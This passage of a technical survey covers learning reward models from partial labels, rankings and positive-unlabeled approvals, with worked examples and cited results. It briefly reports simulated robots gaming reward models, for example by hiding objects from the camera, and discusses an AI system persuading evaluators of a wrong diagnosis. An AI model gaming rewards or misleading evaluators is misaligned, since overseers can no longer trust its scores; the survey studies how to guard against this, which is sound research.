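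Feng, Lv and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Consistent Partial-Label Learning*, obtained stronger guarantees by assuming a specific process. Every set that contains the right label is equally likely, except the complete list. With four options there are seven such sets, and each wrong label is in three of them, so ε = 3/7. The earlier method of asking experts about randomly chosen sets produces such data if the team keeps the sets that get a "yes". The transition matrix of this process has full column rank. The sets therefore reveal the probability of each label even if identical cases can have different answers. Forward correction gives the loss

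−log (total probability that the model assigns to the members of S),

plus a constant, and this loss is classifier-consistent. Feng and colleagues also derive a risk-consistent loss, and training on it turns out to be the same procedure as progressive identification. Their proof assumes the true probabilities in the weights, whereas the algorithm has to use the model's own.

On the CIFAR-10 images, the weighted loss reached 77.9% accuracy and forward correction reached 75.8%. On three easier datasets, their accuracies were within about half a point of each other. When the loss weights are up to date with the model, the gradients of both losses point in exactly the same direction, so the gap on CIFAR-10 must come from details of training, such as the use of outdated weights.

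### When the sets depend on the case

Real evaluators do not draw sets at random. They add the diagnoses that look plausible for this particular patient. The forward-corrected loss tolerates some of this. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* (2025) works with the condition

P(S | x, y) = C(x, S) if y is in S, and 0 otherwise.

The factor C can depend on the patient and on the set, but not on which member of the set is right. The probability of seeing S is then C(x, S) times the total probability of the members of S, and C does not affect training because it does not depend on the model's parameters. A physician who writes "disease B or disease C" more often for older patients satisfies the condition, as long as the physician is equally likely to write it whichever of the two diseases the patient has.

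Suppose instead that the physician sometimes recognises tuberculosis but is rarely sure of lymphoma. Among patients with the same record, 60% have lymphoma (B) and 40% have tuberculosis (C). The physician writes "B or C" for 90% of the B patients and 50% of the C patients, and otherwise names the disease correctly. The labels are 6% "B", 20% "C" and 74% "B or C". The loss is lowest when the model gives B a probability of 6 / (6 + 20) = 23%, so the model ranks tuberculosis above lymphoma even though it is less common. The physician has made no mistakes and ε is 0.9, but the theorem for ε below 1 does not apply because patients with the same record have different diseases. Cour and colleagues note that in such cases no algorithm can find the most probable label from the sets alone unless that label also appears in the most sets. Here C appears in 94% of the sets and B in only 80%.

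Testing is also harder when the extra candidates depend on the case. If every wrong label has the same chance c of being in the set, a model's accuracy is a = (q − c) / (1 − c), where q is the share of its picks that lie in the set. When one of four options is rejected, c is 2/3 and this becomes the opening section's formula, a = 3q − 2. *Realistic Evaluation of Deep Partial-Label Learning Algorithms* uses this relation to show that a team can rank models without true labels. If c varies, a model will score too well if its errors match the extra candidates the physician tends to include.

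Little of the recent work on case-dependent sets proves that a model converges to the right answers. Wang and colleagues, who study questions with several correct labels, call consistent methods for this setting "very challenging" because it is hard to estimate how the sets arise. *Mitigating Instance Entanglement in Instance-Dependent Partial Label Learning* (2026) proposes a training method for such sets. It justifies its loss by similarity to an earlier family of losses, whose consistency proof assumes that the sets are generated in particular ways. In *Amortized Variational Inference for Partial-Label Learning*, Fuchs and Klein (2025) got better results than nine other methods in most settings, but they assume that the sets depend only on the true label.

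Fuchs and Kalinke (2025), in *Partial-Label Learning with Conformal Candidate Cleaning*, prove a narrower result about a method that alternates between training a classifier and deleting unlikely candidates from the sets. The method chooses what to delete using conformal prediction, which builds sets that contain the right label with a chosen probability, such as 95%. Conformal prediction normally needs some true labels for calibration, but Fuchs and Kalinke use the classifier's own predictions and correct for its expected errors. They prove that the conformal sets still contain the right label as often as intended, under conditions that include ε below 1 and a consistent classifier to start from. Their evidence that the deletions make the final classifier more accurate is experimental.

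He, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Tuning the Right Foundation Models is What you Need*, report only measurements. They built case-dependent sets from the labels that a trained network considered most probable for each image. They then ran three methods designed for such sets, once with a conventional network and once with CLIP, a model that had already learned from a large collection of images with text. The accuracies, in percent, were:

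| Dataset | CLIP with no training on the sets | Three methods, conventional network | Same methods, CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.2 | 83.9 to 89.6 | 97.1 to 97.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.4 | 62.3 to 64.6 | 82.1 to 82.6 |
| Aircraft types | 23.1 | 72.5 to 77.9 | 61.4 to 73.5 |

On the two CIFAR datasets, CLIP did about as well without training on any sets as the conventional networks did after training on them. Much of the high accuracy in the last column therefore comes from CLIP's pretraining. The aircraft results are better evidence that the methods can learn from the sets, since pretraining helped CLIP little with aircraft and the methods still reached 61% or more. The confusions came from a network, and people may confuse different things.

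### From labels to lists of answers

The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to lists. As Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026) describe in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, it treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best answer, then the best of those that remain, and so on. As in the earlier formula for choosing the best answer on a list, each answer's chance is its share of the total e^r of the answers that remain. The probability that the best answer lies in a set S is therefore the set's share of the total:

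P(best answer is in S) = (sum of e^r over S) / (sum of e^r over the whole list).

Suppose that answers A, B, C and D have weights e^r of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The best answer is A or B with probability 7/10. The negative logarithm of this probability is Feng and colleagues' forward-corrected loss, with answers in place of classes. The theorem for ε below 1 does not carry over as easily, because it requires a single fixed answer, and under Plackett–Luce even D is the best answer in one judgement out of ten.

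How much can be learned depends on how the sets overlap. Suppose a team asks many evaluators whether the best answer is in {A, B}, asks others about {A, C} and asks others about {A, D}. The three groups say yes 70%, 60% and 50% of the time, which adds up to 180%. This total includes the shares for B, C and D once each and the share for A three times, so it equals 100% plus twice A's share. A's share is therefore 40%, and subtraction gives 30% for B, 20% for C and 10% for D.

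If evaluators never separate A from B, the team learns only that the two weights add up to 7. Weights of 4 and 3, 6 and 1, or 1 and 6 all fit the data perfectly. With β at 0.5 and equal reference probabilities, a policy trained on the rewards would prefer A to B by 1.8 to 1 in the first case and by 36 to 1 in the second, and would prefer B to A by 36 to 1 in the third. The team cannot tell which of these policies the evaluators would want, even if it collects more sets of this kind.

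### Ties and partial rankings

An evaluator who marks A and B as tied may mean that they are equally good, or only that it is hard to tell which is better. If they are equally good, their rewards should be equal, and a team can count the tie as half a win for each. If the evaluator cannot tell, the label is a candidate set, which for a single pair has no effect on training, as shown earlier. Counting that label as half a win for each would train the reward model to treat A and B as equal, although the evaluator did not judge them to be.

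Katkuri and colleagues mention that labellers may record "no discernible preference", but the Bradley–Terry loss they give has no term for such labels. Ignoring them is harmless only if labellers who lean towards answer A mark ties at the same rate as those who lean towards answer B. Suppose 60% of labellers lean towards A and half of them mark a tie, while only a tenth of the 40% who lean towards B do. Of every 100 labellers, 30 then vote for A and 36 for B, so the reward model wrongly ranks B above A.

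A team might wrongly convert the label "A or B is the best of the four" into four comparisons, in which A and B each beat C and D. If A is the best, B could still be the worst. In a Plackett–Luce model where A, B, C and D have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, C ranks above B in 23% of the rankings where A or B comes first. Recording a win for B every time would exaggerate its lead over C.

A partial ranking corresponds to a set of complete rankings. "A and B are the top two" includes every ranking that starts with A and then B, or with B and then A. Under Plackett–Luce, we can add up their probabilities:

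4/10 × 3/6 + 3/10 × 4/7 = 0.37.

With weights of 6 and 1 instead of 4 and 3, the probability is 0.22. So this label carries information about how far apart A and B are, which "A or B is the best" does not. It does not show which one is better, because swapping their weights leaves the probability unchanged.

Averaging the loss over the compatible rankings can favour the wrong order. *Structured Prediction with Partial Labelling through the Infimum Loss* gives an example with three items, in which the true order is A, C, B. In this example, 90% of evaluators say only "A is above C", and the other 10% give the full order. The incomplete label allows three orders: A, B, C; B, A, C; and A, C, B. If the loss counts the pairs that a prediction puts in the wrong order, averaging over the three gives A, B, C an expected loss of 0.7 and the true order 0.9. A, B, C has the lower loss only because it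 lies between the other two orders. With the infimum loss, the true order has a loss of 0 and A, B, C has a loss of 0.1.

Some teams avoid the problem by asking for complete rankings. Katkuri and colleagues had a vision-language model rank three to five images of a simulated robot's progress. Fitting a Plackett–Luce model to the full rankings produced about as good a reward model as splitting each ranking into pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry. But an evaluator who has to rank everything must guess the order of answers that look alike, and the resulting ranking does not show which parts were guesses.

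### When a wrong answer is persuasive

Suppose that lymphoma (B) is correct, but the AI system argues so well for tuberculosis (C) that every evaluator who lists B also lists C. Then ε is 1. A reward model that ranks C first always picks a diagnosis in the set, and so does one that ranks B first. The bound on the true error rate is infinite because it divides by 1 − ε, which is zero. The infimum loss also fails, because B and C both belong to every set.

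Training will still rank the candidates. The weighted methods favour whichever candidate the model preferred at the start, and that preference may come from other comparisons in which well-argued answers won. If such wrong answers exist for 10% of questions, a reward model that always picks an answer from the set could still be wrong on all of those questions.

It helps little if evaluators separate the two answers only very occasionally, because the guarantees also assume that they never leave out the right one. Suppose B is right, and evaluators write "B or C" 98% of the time, "B" 0.5% of the time and "C" 1.5% of the time. C then appears in more sets than B, and both the infimum loss and forward correction will favour C. The larger the share of "B or C", the fewer mistakes it takes to reverse the result.

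A team can at least find out where this might be happening by collecting sets from several evaluators for the same question. If B and C appear in every set, the team knows that these evaluators cannot tell them apart. To find out which is right, it needs an evaluator who can tell them apart, or a test such as a biopsy.

### When several answers are correct

Partial-label theory assumes that only one member of the set is right. *Partial Label Learning for Automated Theorem Proving* (Zombori and Indruck, 2025) applies the theory's methods to a problem where this is false, because a theorem can have many valid proofs. Its program, plCoP, searches for proofs, trains a network on those it finds, and uses the network to guide the next search. The program accepts only valid steps, so no wrong proof can enter the set, however persuasive.

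The forward-corrected loss depends only on the total probability of the known proofs, not on how the network divides that total among them. In practice, training tends to concentrate the total on one proof. Suppose a network gives each proof of a theorem a separate score r, and two known proofs start with weights e^r of 1.1 and 1. Small gradient steps on this loss raise the larger weight faster. By the time the larger weight reaches 110, the smaller has reached only 10, and it can never rise above 11.

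Zombori and Indruck compared this loss with three alternatives. The uniform loss raises every known proof towards the same probability. The 0.5-merit loss is a compromise that gives likelier proofs more weight, but less than in proportion to their probability. Libra, named for the scales, raises the total while trying to preserve the ratios between the proofs. The baseline imitates the search statistics of the previous round. The table shows how many problems each version solved, after five rounds on two sets of general mathematical problems and after ten rounds on 1,000 arithmetic problems:

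| Training method | M2K | MPTP2078 | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,059 | 507 | 408 |
| Total probability | 1,136 | 566 | 278 |
| Uniform | 1,170 | 513 | 485 |
| 0.5-merit | 1,183 | 647 | 505 |
| Libra | 1,205 | 620 | 500 |

The two compromises did best overall, but the evidence for an exact order is weak. When Zombori and Indruck repeated shorter runs five times, the results varied too much to rank the methods clearly. Training on only the shortest proof of each theorem solved 1,175 problems on M2K, outperforming two of the methods that used all the proofs. The arithmetic results are especially hard to interpret because only one of the 80 problems solved at the start had a second proof. The total-probability, uniform and 0.5-merit losses are identical when a problem has a single proof, so the large gap in their results must come from the few problems with more than one proof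 or from chance.

For a reward model, the right loss depends on what the evaluator meant by the set. If the set contains answers A and B and both are correct, both should score well, so a loss that requires a high score for only one of them is too weak. If only one is correct, raising both scores trains the reward model to reward a wrong answer. An evaluator could record "A, B" in either case, so a team has to ask evaluators which they mean.

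The theorem-proving sets are also incomplete because they contain only the proofs that the search found. Raising the probability of those proofs lowers the probability of everything else, including valid proofs that nobody has found.

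## What can be learned from approvals when silence is not disapproval?

Proofs found by a theorem prover are known to be valid, but any other candidate proof may be valid or invalid. Human approvals are often similar. A clinician who ticks a diagnosis only if a biopsy happens to confirm it may leave correct diagnoses unticked. *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008) describes a database of over 4,000 proteins involved in signalling across cell membranes. When asked for proteins that are not involved, a biologist could answer only "all other proteins". But a manual check of 4,906 records from outside the database found 348 that belonged in it.

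How much positive-unlabeled (PU) learning can recover from such data depends on which correct answers get ticks.

### When every correct answer has the same chance of a tick

The standard assumption is that answers are "selected completely at random" (SCAR). Wrong answers never get a tick, and every correct answer has the same chance c of getting one, however easy or hard it is to check. The next section drops the requirement that the chance be equal. For an answer x, SCAR gives

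P(ticked | x) = P(correct | x) × P(ticked | correct, x) = c × P(correct | x).

Elkan and Noto point out that a model trained only to predict ticks therefore ranks answers correctly. If people tick half of the correct answers (c = 0.5), and three types of answer are correct 50%, 80% and 99% of the time, their tick rates are 25%, 40% and 49.5%. The order is right even if c is unknown, so a system that generates several answers and returns the highest-scoring one can use the scores without correcting them.

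Training a policy also depends on the gaps between rewards, which vary with the model output used as the reward. If the reward is the predicted probability of a tick, every gap shrinks by the factor c, which a team can offset by tuning β. If it is the logarithm of that probability, every reward shifts by log c, which has no effect on the policy. But a classifier's raw score is usually the log-odds, and using ticks distorts the gaps between log-odds. For the three types above, the true log-odds are 0, 1.39 and 4.60, while the log-odds of a tick are −1.10, −0.41 and −0.02. The step from 80% to 99% should be more than twice as large as the step from 50% to 80%, but it is only about half as large.

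Deciding whether an answer is good enough requires knowing c itself. Elkan and Noto estimate it as the average predicted tick rate among held-out answers that have ticks. In a simulation with a true value of 0.2, this gave 0.193. But the derivation assumes that every ticked answer belongs to a type that is always correct. Suppose two equally common types are correct 80% and 20% of the time, and c is 0.5. Their tick rates are 40% and 10%, and four fifths of the ticks go to the better type, so the estimate of c is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34. Dividing the better type's 40% tick rate by 0.34 would imply that 118% of its answers are correct.

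### Rebuilding the risk without any wrong answers

A team can also train a classifier of right and wrong answers directly. In 2014, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, rewrote the risk so that it no longer required labelled negatives. Let π be the share of all answers that are correct (the class prior). The true risk is

R = π E_correct[ℓ(right)] + (1 − π) E_wrong[ℓ(wrong)],

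where ℓ(right) is the loss if the answer counts as right and ℓ(wrong) the loss if it counts as wrong. Under SCAR, the ticked answers are a random sample of the correct ones, so they supply the first term. The team has no sample of wrong answers for the second.

It does have a sample of all answers, which mixes the two groups. Treating every answer in that sample as wrong gives an average loss of

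E_all[ℓ(wrong)] = π E_correct[ℓ(wrong)] + (1 − π) E_wrong[ℓ(wrong)].

The last term is the missing one. Subtracting the correct answers' contribution, which the ticked answers also reveal, leaves

(1 − π) E_wrong[ℓ(wrong)] = E_all[ℓ(wrong)] − π E_ticked[ℓ(wrong)].

The whole risk is therefore

R = π E_ticked[ℓ(right)] + E_all[ℓ(wrong)] − π E_ticked[ℓ(wrong)].

The option-by-option formula for rejections has a counterpart for approvals. Suppose 30% of all answers are correct, and a classifier accepts 90% of the ticked answers and 40% of all answers. The correct answers it accepts make up 0.3 × 90% = 27% of all answers, so the wrong answers it accepts make up 40% − 27% = 13%. It also rejects correct answers that make up 3% of all answers. Its error rate is therefore 13% + 3% = 16%, which can be calculated without labelling any answers as wrong.

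The formula amounts to a corrected loss for each answer. If c is one half and the sample of all answers includes the ticked ones, a ticked answer has the loss 2ℓ(right) − ℓ(wrong) and an unticked one has ℓ(wrong). A correct answer is ticked half the time, so its average loss is ℓ(right).

The 2014 paper used a shorter version of the formula that is valid only if ℓ(right) and ℓ(wrong) always sum to 1. The hinge loss, which support vector machines use, doesn't meet this condition, so it adds a spurious penalty that grows with π. Du Plessis and colleagues trained a classifier to separate handwritten zeros from sevens when 90% of the unlabeled digits were positive. With the hinge loss, the classifier labeled every digit positive and had an error rate of 9.9%. A loss that meets the condition reduced the error rate to 1.8%, but such losses are not convex and are harder to minimise. *Convex Formulation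 for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015) avoided both the penalty and the non-convexity by using different losses for positive and unlabeled examples.

With the logistic loss, the full formula becomes

R = E_all[log(1 + e^s)] − π E_ticked[s],

where s is the answer's score. Training raises the scores of ticked answers and penalises high scores in general, and π sets the balance between the two.

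### Finding the share of correct answers

If the team uses an estimate π̂ instead of the true π, the classifier that minimises this risk estimates each answer's probability of being correct as π̂/π times the true value, as long as the result stays below 1. This preserves the ranking of answers but moves the cut-off between good and bad ones. Suppose 30% of answers are correct. A team that assumes 20% will accept only types of answer that are correct more than 75% of the time, and a team that assumes 40% will accept those above 37.5%. If π̂ is at most half of π, no answer gets an estimated probability above one half, so the classifier rejects everything. Du Plessis and colleagues identified this limit and also showed that errors in π̂ matter less when most of the unlabeled examples are positive.

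As the earlier example of clinicians' ticks showed, ticks and unlabeled answers alone do not determine π. The remedy is easier to see with several types of answer:

| Type of answer | Share of ticked answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| X | 50% | 20% |
| Y | 50% | 30% |
| Z | 0% | 50% |

The correct answers could be 40% of all answers (every X and two thirds of the Ys) or 20% (half of the Xs and a third of the Ys). In both cases, half of the correct answers are X and half are Y, as SCAR requires, so both would produce the same data. If 10% of all answers have ticks, π, the share of answers that are correct, could be anything from 10% to 40%.

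Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) give a general version of this argument in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*. Given any valid split into correct and wrong answers, moving a representative sample of the correct ones into the wrong group produces another valid split. They credit the usual remedy, a condition called irreducibility, to *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010). It requires that the distribution of wrong answers not be a mixture of the correct answers' distribution and something else. In the example, a π of 20% would violate this, because the wrong answers would include equal numbers of Xs and Ys that look exactly like the correct answers. Only the largest possible value, 40%, satisfies the condition.

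Irreducibility identifies π, but estimates of it can still converge arbitrarily slowly. Garg and colleagues use a somewhat stronger condition, that a classifier can isolate some group of answers that are all correct. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a classifier to separate ticked answers from unlabeled ones.
2. On held-out data, take the answers that score above some threshold. Divide their share of the unlabeled answers by their share of the ticked ones.
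3. Choose the threshold that makes this ratio small without leaving too few answers to measure it reliably.

If the top group consists of the Xs, the ratio is 20% / 50% = 40%. When the top group is pure, the error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n. A higher threshold tends to make the group purer but the ratio noisier.

Garg and colleagues tested an extended version, which retrains the classifier between estimates, on data with a true π of 50%. Its estimate was off by 0.8 percentage points on film reviews and 2.6 points on a two-class version of the CIFAR-10 images. Elkan and Noto's estimator was off by 12 points on the reviews and 19 on the images. The new method's error on the images rose to 22.5 points with a simpler network, so a good estimate depends on a classifier that can find a nearly pure group.

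Persuasive wrong answers are a problem here too. Suppose that π is really 30%, because a quarter of the Xs and half of the Ys are wrong. The ticked answers are still half X and half Y, so the method still gives 40%. The method can never detect wrong answers mixed in with every type of correct answer, so it overstates how often the system is right. An audit of a random sample would reveal the true share, but only if the auditors can recognise wrong answers.

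### When the estimated loss on wrong answers is negative

Even with the right π, the formula can produce impossible values. Suppose π is 0.3. A model's average loss is 0.4 if every unlabeled answer counts as wrong, and 1.5 if the ticked answers count as wrong. The estimated contribution of the wrong answers to the risk is then

0.4 − 0.3 × 1.5 = −0.05.

No individual loss is negative, so the true contribution cannot be negative either. Under SCAR, the correct answers in the population should have about the same losses as the ticked ones. The correct answers alone should then add 0.45 to the average loss over all answers, which is more than the whole average of 0.4.

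A negative estimate is rare when the model is chosen in advance. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (Kiryo, Niu and colleagues, 2017) gives a bound on how often it occurs. If losses lie between 0 and 1 and the wrong answers truly contribute 0.1, the bound implies that 100 ticked and 1,000 unlabeled answers give a negative estimate less than once in 30,000 samples. But training searches for the model with the lowest estimate, and a flexible network can lower the estimate by memorising ticks, just as it can memorise rejections. If the network raises the scores of the ticked answers until their loss as wrong answers reaches 3, the estimated contribution falls to −0.5, even with no change for any other answer. With the logistic loss, the estimate has no lower limit. Counting the ticked answers in the sample of all answers does not help, because the loss 2ℓ(right) −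 ℓ(wrong) also falls without limit as the score rises.

Kiryo and colleagues demonstrated this by training a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled ones. The estimated training risk kept falling and became negative. The risk on test data ended up higher than that of a network trained on the same 100 even digits and just 50 labelled odd ones. Their remedy is to replace an impossible estimate with zero:

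R = π E_ticked[ℓ(right)] + max(0, E_all[ℓ(wrong)] − π E_ticked[ℓ(wrong)]).

In practice, the algorithm trains on small batches of data, and when a batch gives a negative value, it takes a step that pushes the value back up. The corrected estimate is slightly too high on average, but for a fixed model this bias shrinks exponentially with more data, and the method remains consistent. With the correction, the network in the digit experiment reached the lowest test risk of the three.

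The correction also prevented overfitting on four larger tasks with 1,000 labelled positives each. Kiryo and colleagues then tested values of π up to 20% too low or too high. Low values did more harm than high ones, and on some datasets a value 10% too high gave the best result. They suggest that a higher π makes the correction take effect more often, which can outweigh the bias it adds.

Setting the estimate to zero stops one way of overfitting, but the network can still learn to treat unticked correct answers as wrong. To counter this, Garg and colleagues set aside the fraction π of unlabeled examples that currently look most positive in each pass through the data. On their two-class CIFAR-10 task, with the true π supplied, this reached 82.3% accuracy, compared with 77.2% for the non-negative correction. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* (2026) adapts the non-negative estimator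 to data with imbalanced classes and some unlabeled positives that are hard to tell from negatives.

The corrected loss for complementary labels has the same fault. To find the cause, Chou, Niu and colleagues (2020), in *Unbiased Risk Estimators Can Mislead*, trained networks on this loss in two ways. The estimated risk became strongly negative when each image kept a single rejected class throughout training. When each image got a newly drawn rejected class in every pass, the risk fluctuated but did not stay negative. The loss is unbiased only when averaged over all the rejected classes an image could have received, and a network trained repeatedly on the same one can fit it instead of the average.

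A team cannot resample rejections without knowing the true label, and it cannot resample approvals either. Chou and colleagues therefore accept some bias to make training steadier. They use losses that are never negative, such as the forward-corrected −log(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the rejected option. In their experiments, such losses outperformed the unbiased ones.

### Comparing PU methods without labelled negatives

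Published accuracies for PU methods often depend on labelled negatives, which a team with only approvals would not have. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, found that many methods are tuned on a validation set that includes such negatives. They tested 17 methods on two image and two tabular datasets, and also tuned them using two scores that need only positive and unlabeled data.

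One score estimates accuracy by the same algebra as the risk:

accuracy = 2π × (share of ticked answers accepted) + (share of all answers rejected) − π.

For the classifier with a 16% error rate above, this gives 0.54 + 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.84. It requires π, but the other score does not. That one estimates the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A team can instead measure how often a ticked answer scores higher than an unlabeled one. If a share π of the unlabeled answers is correct, this happens with probability

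(1 − π) × AUC + π/2,

because a ticked answer beats an unticked correct one half the time. A higher value always means a higher AUC, whatever π is. Under SCAR, a team that needs only a good ranking can therefore choose between reward models using approvals alone.

Some results changed greatly without the labelled negatives. On one CIFAR-10 task with two equally common classes, the Holistic-PU method was 81.8% accurate when its settings were chosen using true labels, but 50.2% accurate, no better than guessing, when they were chosen using the accuracy estimate. Choosing by the AUC estimate can also lead to a model that ranks well but has its cut-off in the wrong place. The model chosen this way for the VPU method had an AUC of 0.93 but was only 66% accurate.

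Wang and colleagues also found that many comparisons use the wrong kind of unlabeled sample. The unbiased risk requires a sample of all answers, but researchers often create test data by ticking some positives and removing them from the unlabeled set. If half of all answers are correct and half of those get ticks, only a third of the remaining answers are correct, so the formula subtracts too much. Methods that rely on it got worse as the number of ticks rose, although more ticks should help. Putting the ticked examples back into the unlabeled set solves the problem, and raised the original unbiased method from 80.2% to 85.9% on the CIFAR-10 task.

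No method was best on every task. With settings chosen by the accuracy estimate, a repaired version of Dist-PU came first on one task with 87.1%. It scored only 72.6% on a second task, which divided the same ten image classes into positives and negatives differently, while the best method there reached 79.1%. The repaired version of the 2015 unbiased method was within two points of the best on both tasks, so much of the apparent progress since then may come from how researchers set up their comparisons.

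### First uses for rewards in robotics

Researchers used PU learning to train rewards for simulated robots before PU-DPO and ImplicitRM applied related ideas to language models. In *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, Xu and Denil (2019) started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains a classifier to separate an expert's behaviour from the robot's and rewards the robot for behaviour classified as the expert's. This works while the robot is bad at the task. Once the robot starts to succeed, the classifier has to label its successes as negative, which it can do only by using irrelevant details of the images. Xu and Denil instead treated the expert's demonstrations as positive and the robot's behaviour as unlabeled, and used the non-negative correction. When the task was to lift an object with a robot arm, the robot came close to the expert's performance and learned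 faster than with GAIL.

They also applied the idea to reward models trained on scored examples. Robots that optimised an ordinary reward model learned to exploit its errors:

- A walking robot held a walking pose without moving.
- An arm that was supposed to lift an object dropped it and kept its gripper outside the camera's view.
- An arm that was supposed to stack blocks hid all the objects from the camera.

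The reward model gave high scores in all these cases. Xu and Denil added a second classifier to predict where the reward model was reliable, using the situations with known scores as positives and the robot's own experience as unlabeled data. They set the reward to zero in any situation classified as unreliable. This removed the reward in all three cases, and on the lifting task the robot did about as well as one trained on the true reward. Taking the lowest score from several reward models, a common safeguard, helped the walking robot at first, but its performance soon deteriorated. However, setting rewards to zero means that a robot may get nothing for finding a good but unfamiliar solution.

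Xu and Denil chose π by trial and error. On the lifting task, the imitation classifier labeled nearly everything a failure when π was low and nearly everything a success when it was high, and 0.5 worked best. They acknowledge that a fixed value is not strictly correct, since the share of successes should rise as the robot improves. A team without access to the true reward would find it harder to tell which value works best.

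Żołna, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience*, avoided the moving target by training only on stored episodes. They had 8,000 episodes for each of four tasks with a robot arm and used 161 to 298 of them as demonstrations. They set π to 0.5 throughout, although only about 25% of the episodes were successful. The resulting robots still outperformed robots trained to imitate the stored behaviour on all four tasks. On a banana-stacking task, the average return was 257 with the PU loss, 232 when the reward model treated all unlabeled behaviour as failure, and 300 with the true reward. By the rule for a wrong π, doubling π doubles the learned probabilities up to a maximum of 1 and preserves their order except for ties at 1, which may explain why the error did so little harm.

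The demonstrations also met the SCAR assumption unusually well. Żołna and colleagues used the true rewards to find the successful episodes and gave each one the same 1-in-16 chance of becoming a demonstration. People, however, are more likely to approve AI answers that they happened to read, understood or could easily check.

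## What if approvals are missing for a reason?

Without SCAR, the chance that a correct answer gets a tick can depend on the answer. For an answer x, this chance is the propensity, e(x). With η(x) for the probability that the answer is correct, and no ticks for wrong answers,

P(ticked | x) = η(x) × e(x).

SCAR is the special case in which e(x) is constant. Once e(x) can vary, a tick rate of 40% has many explanations. For example, 80% of the answers could be correct, with half of those ticked, or 50% could be correct, with 80% of those ticked.

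### Why ticks cannot separate quality from propensity

We cannot determine which of these explanations is right, however much data we collect. Let s(x) be the tick rate, let η′(x) be any positive function between s(x) and 1, and let e′(x) = s(x)/η′(x). Then e′(x) is a valid propensity because it lies between 0 and 1, and η′(x) × e′(x) = s(x), so the new pair gives the same tick rate as the true pair. We can therefore infer from the ticks only that η(x) is at least s(x).

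At one extreme, people tick every correct answer, so η(x) = s(x). Bekker and Davis (2018) warn in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that a learning algorithm can settle on this solution because it fits the data perfectly. At the other extreme, every type of answer that ever gets a tick is always correct, and people overlook the answers of that type that they leave unticked.

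Under SCAR, a team could at least rank answers by their tick rates, but without it even the ranking can be wrong. Suppose short factual answers get ticks 45% of the time and long explanations 40%. If users tick 90% of the correct factual answers but only 50% of the correct explanations, then the factual answers are correct 50% of the time and the explanations 80%. A reward model trained on the ticks would score the short answers higher, even though they are correct less often.

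Knowing the overall share of correct answers would not fix this. If the two types are equally common, 65% of all answers are correct. But the share would also be 65% if the factual answers were correct 80% of the time and the explanations 50%, and the propensities were 56% and 80%.

### Restrictions that work

Bekker and Davis call positives "selected at random" (SAR) if the propensity depends only on recorded features of the example. Every explanation above is still possible under SAR, so a team needs a further restriction.

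**Known propensities.** A hospital may have a protocol that determines which patients get a test. The team can then divide each tick rate by the known propensity. To train a model directly, it can give each ticked answer the loss

ℓ(right)/e(x) − (1/e(x) − 1) ℓ(wrong)

and each unticked answer the loss ℓ(wrong). A correct answer then has an average loss of ℓ(right), as it should. With a propensity of 2%, however, the two weights are 50 and −49, so a handful of ticks can dominate training. With a propensity of zero, correct answers of that type never get ticks, and the team learns nothing about them.

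Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity depends on only some of the features, perhaps because the person choosing examples saw only those. Suppose it depends only on whether an answer is short or long. SCAR then holds within each group, so the team can treat short and long answers as two separate problems. For each, the team needs a recognisable set of answers that are always correct. If such a set of short answers gets ticks 50% of the time, the propensity for short answers is 50%, and other short answers with a tick rate of 40% must be correct 80% of the time. If the corresponding set of long answers gets ticks 80% of the time, other long answers with a tick rate of 40% are correct only 50% of the time.

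Bekker and Davis give the example of web pages with a "buy" button, which are commercial regardless of what else the person selecting them looked at. Their algorithm, SAR-EM, fits models of η and e together by expectation-maximisation. They shrink the estimated propensities at every step to steer it away from the solution in which people tick every correct item, so the preference for low propensities is a design choice rather than something learned from the data.

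Experts can fully label a random sample of ticked and unticked answers by judging whether each one is correct. For each type of answer, the share of correct answers that were ticked then estimates the propensity, which is the chance that a correct answer gets a tick. This requires experts who can recognise correct answers that nobody ticked.

### ImplicitRM: learning from copies and clicks

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, try to learn both factors from users' behaviour. Their method, ImplicitRM, uses an action such as copying an answer as a sign of approval. Users often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a conversational reply, however much they like it. The method assumes that users copy an answer exactly when they like it and are also inclined to act, which divides the data into four groups:

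| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer | Copies it | Does not copy it |
| Dislikes the answer | Does not copy it | Does not copy it |

Only the users who copy reveal their group. ImplicitRM therefore trains two small networks on the same representation of the prompt and answer. One estimates the probability p that the user likes the answer, and the other estimates the probability t that the user is inclined to act. If the user did not copy the answer, the other three groups have these probabilities, apart from a small constant that keeps the calculation stable:

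- likes it, not inclined to act: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- dislikes it, inclined to act: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- dislikes it, not inclined to act: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The preference network then trains on a soft label w, with the loss

−w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p).

For a copied answer, w is 1, and for an uncopied one, w is p(1 − t)/(1 − pt), the probability that the user liked it anyway. The other network trains the same way on the probability that the user was inclined to act. After each update, the method recalculates the groups.

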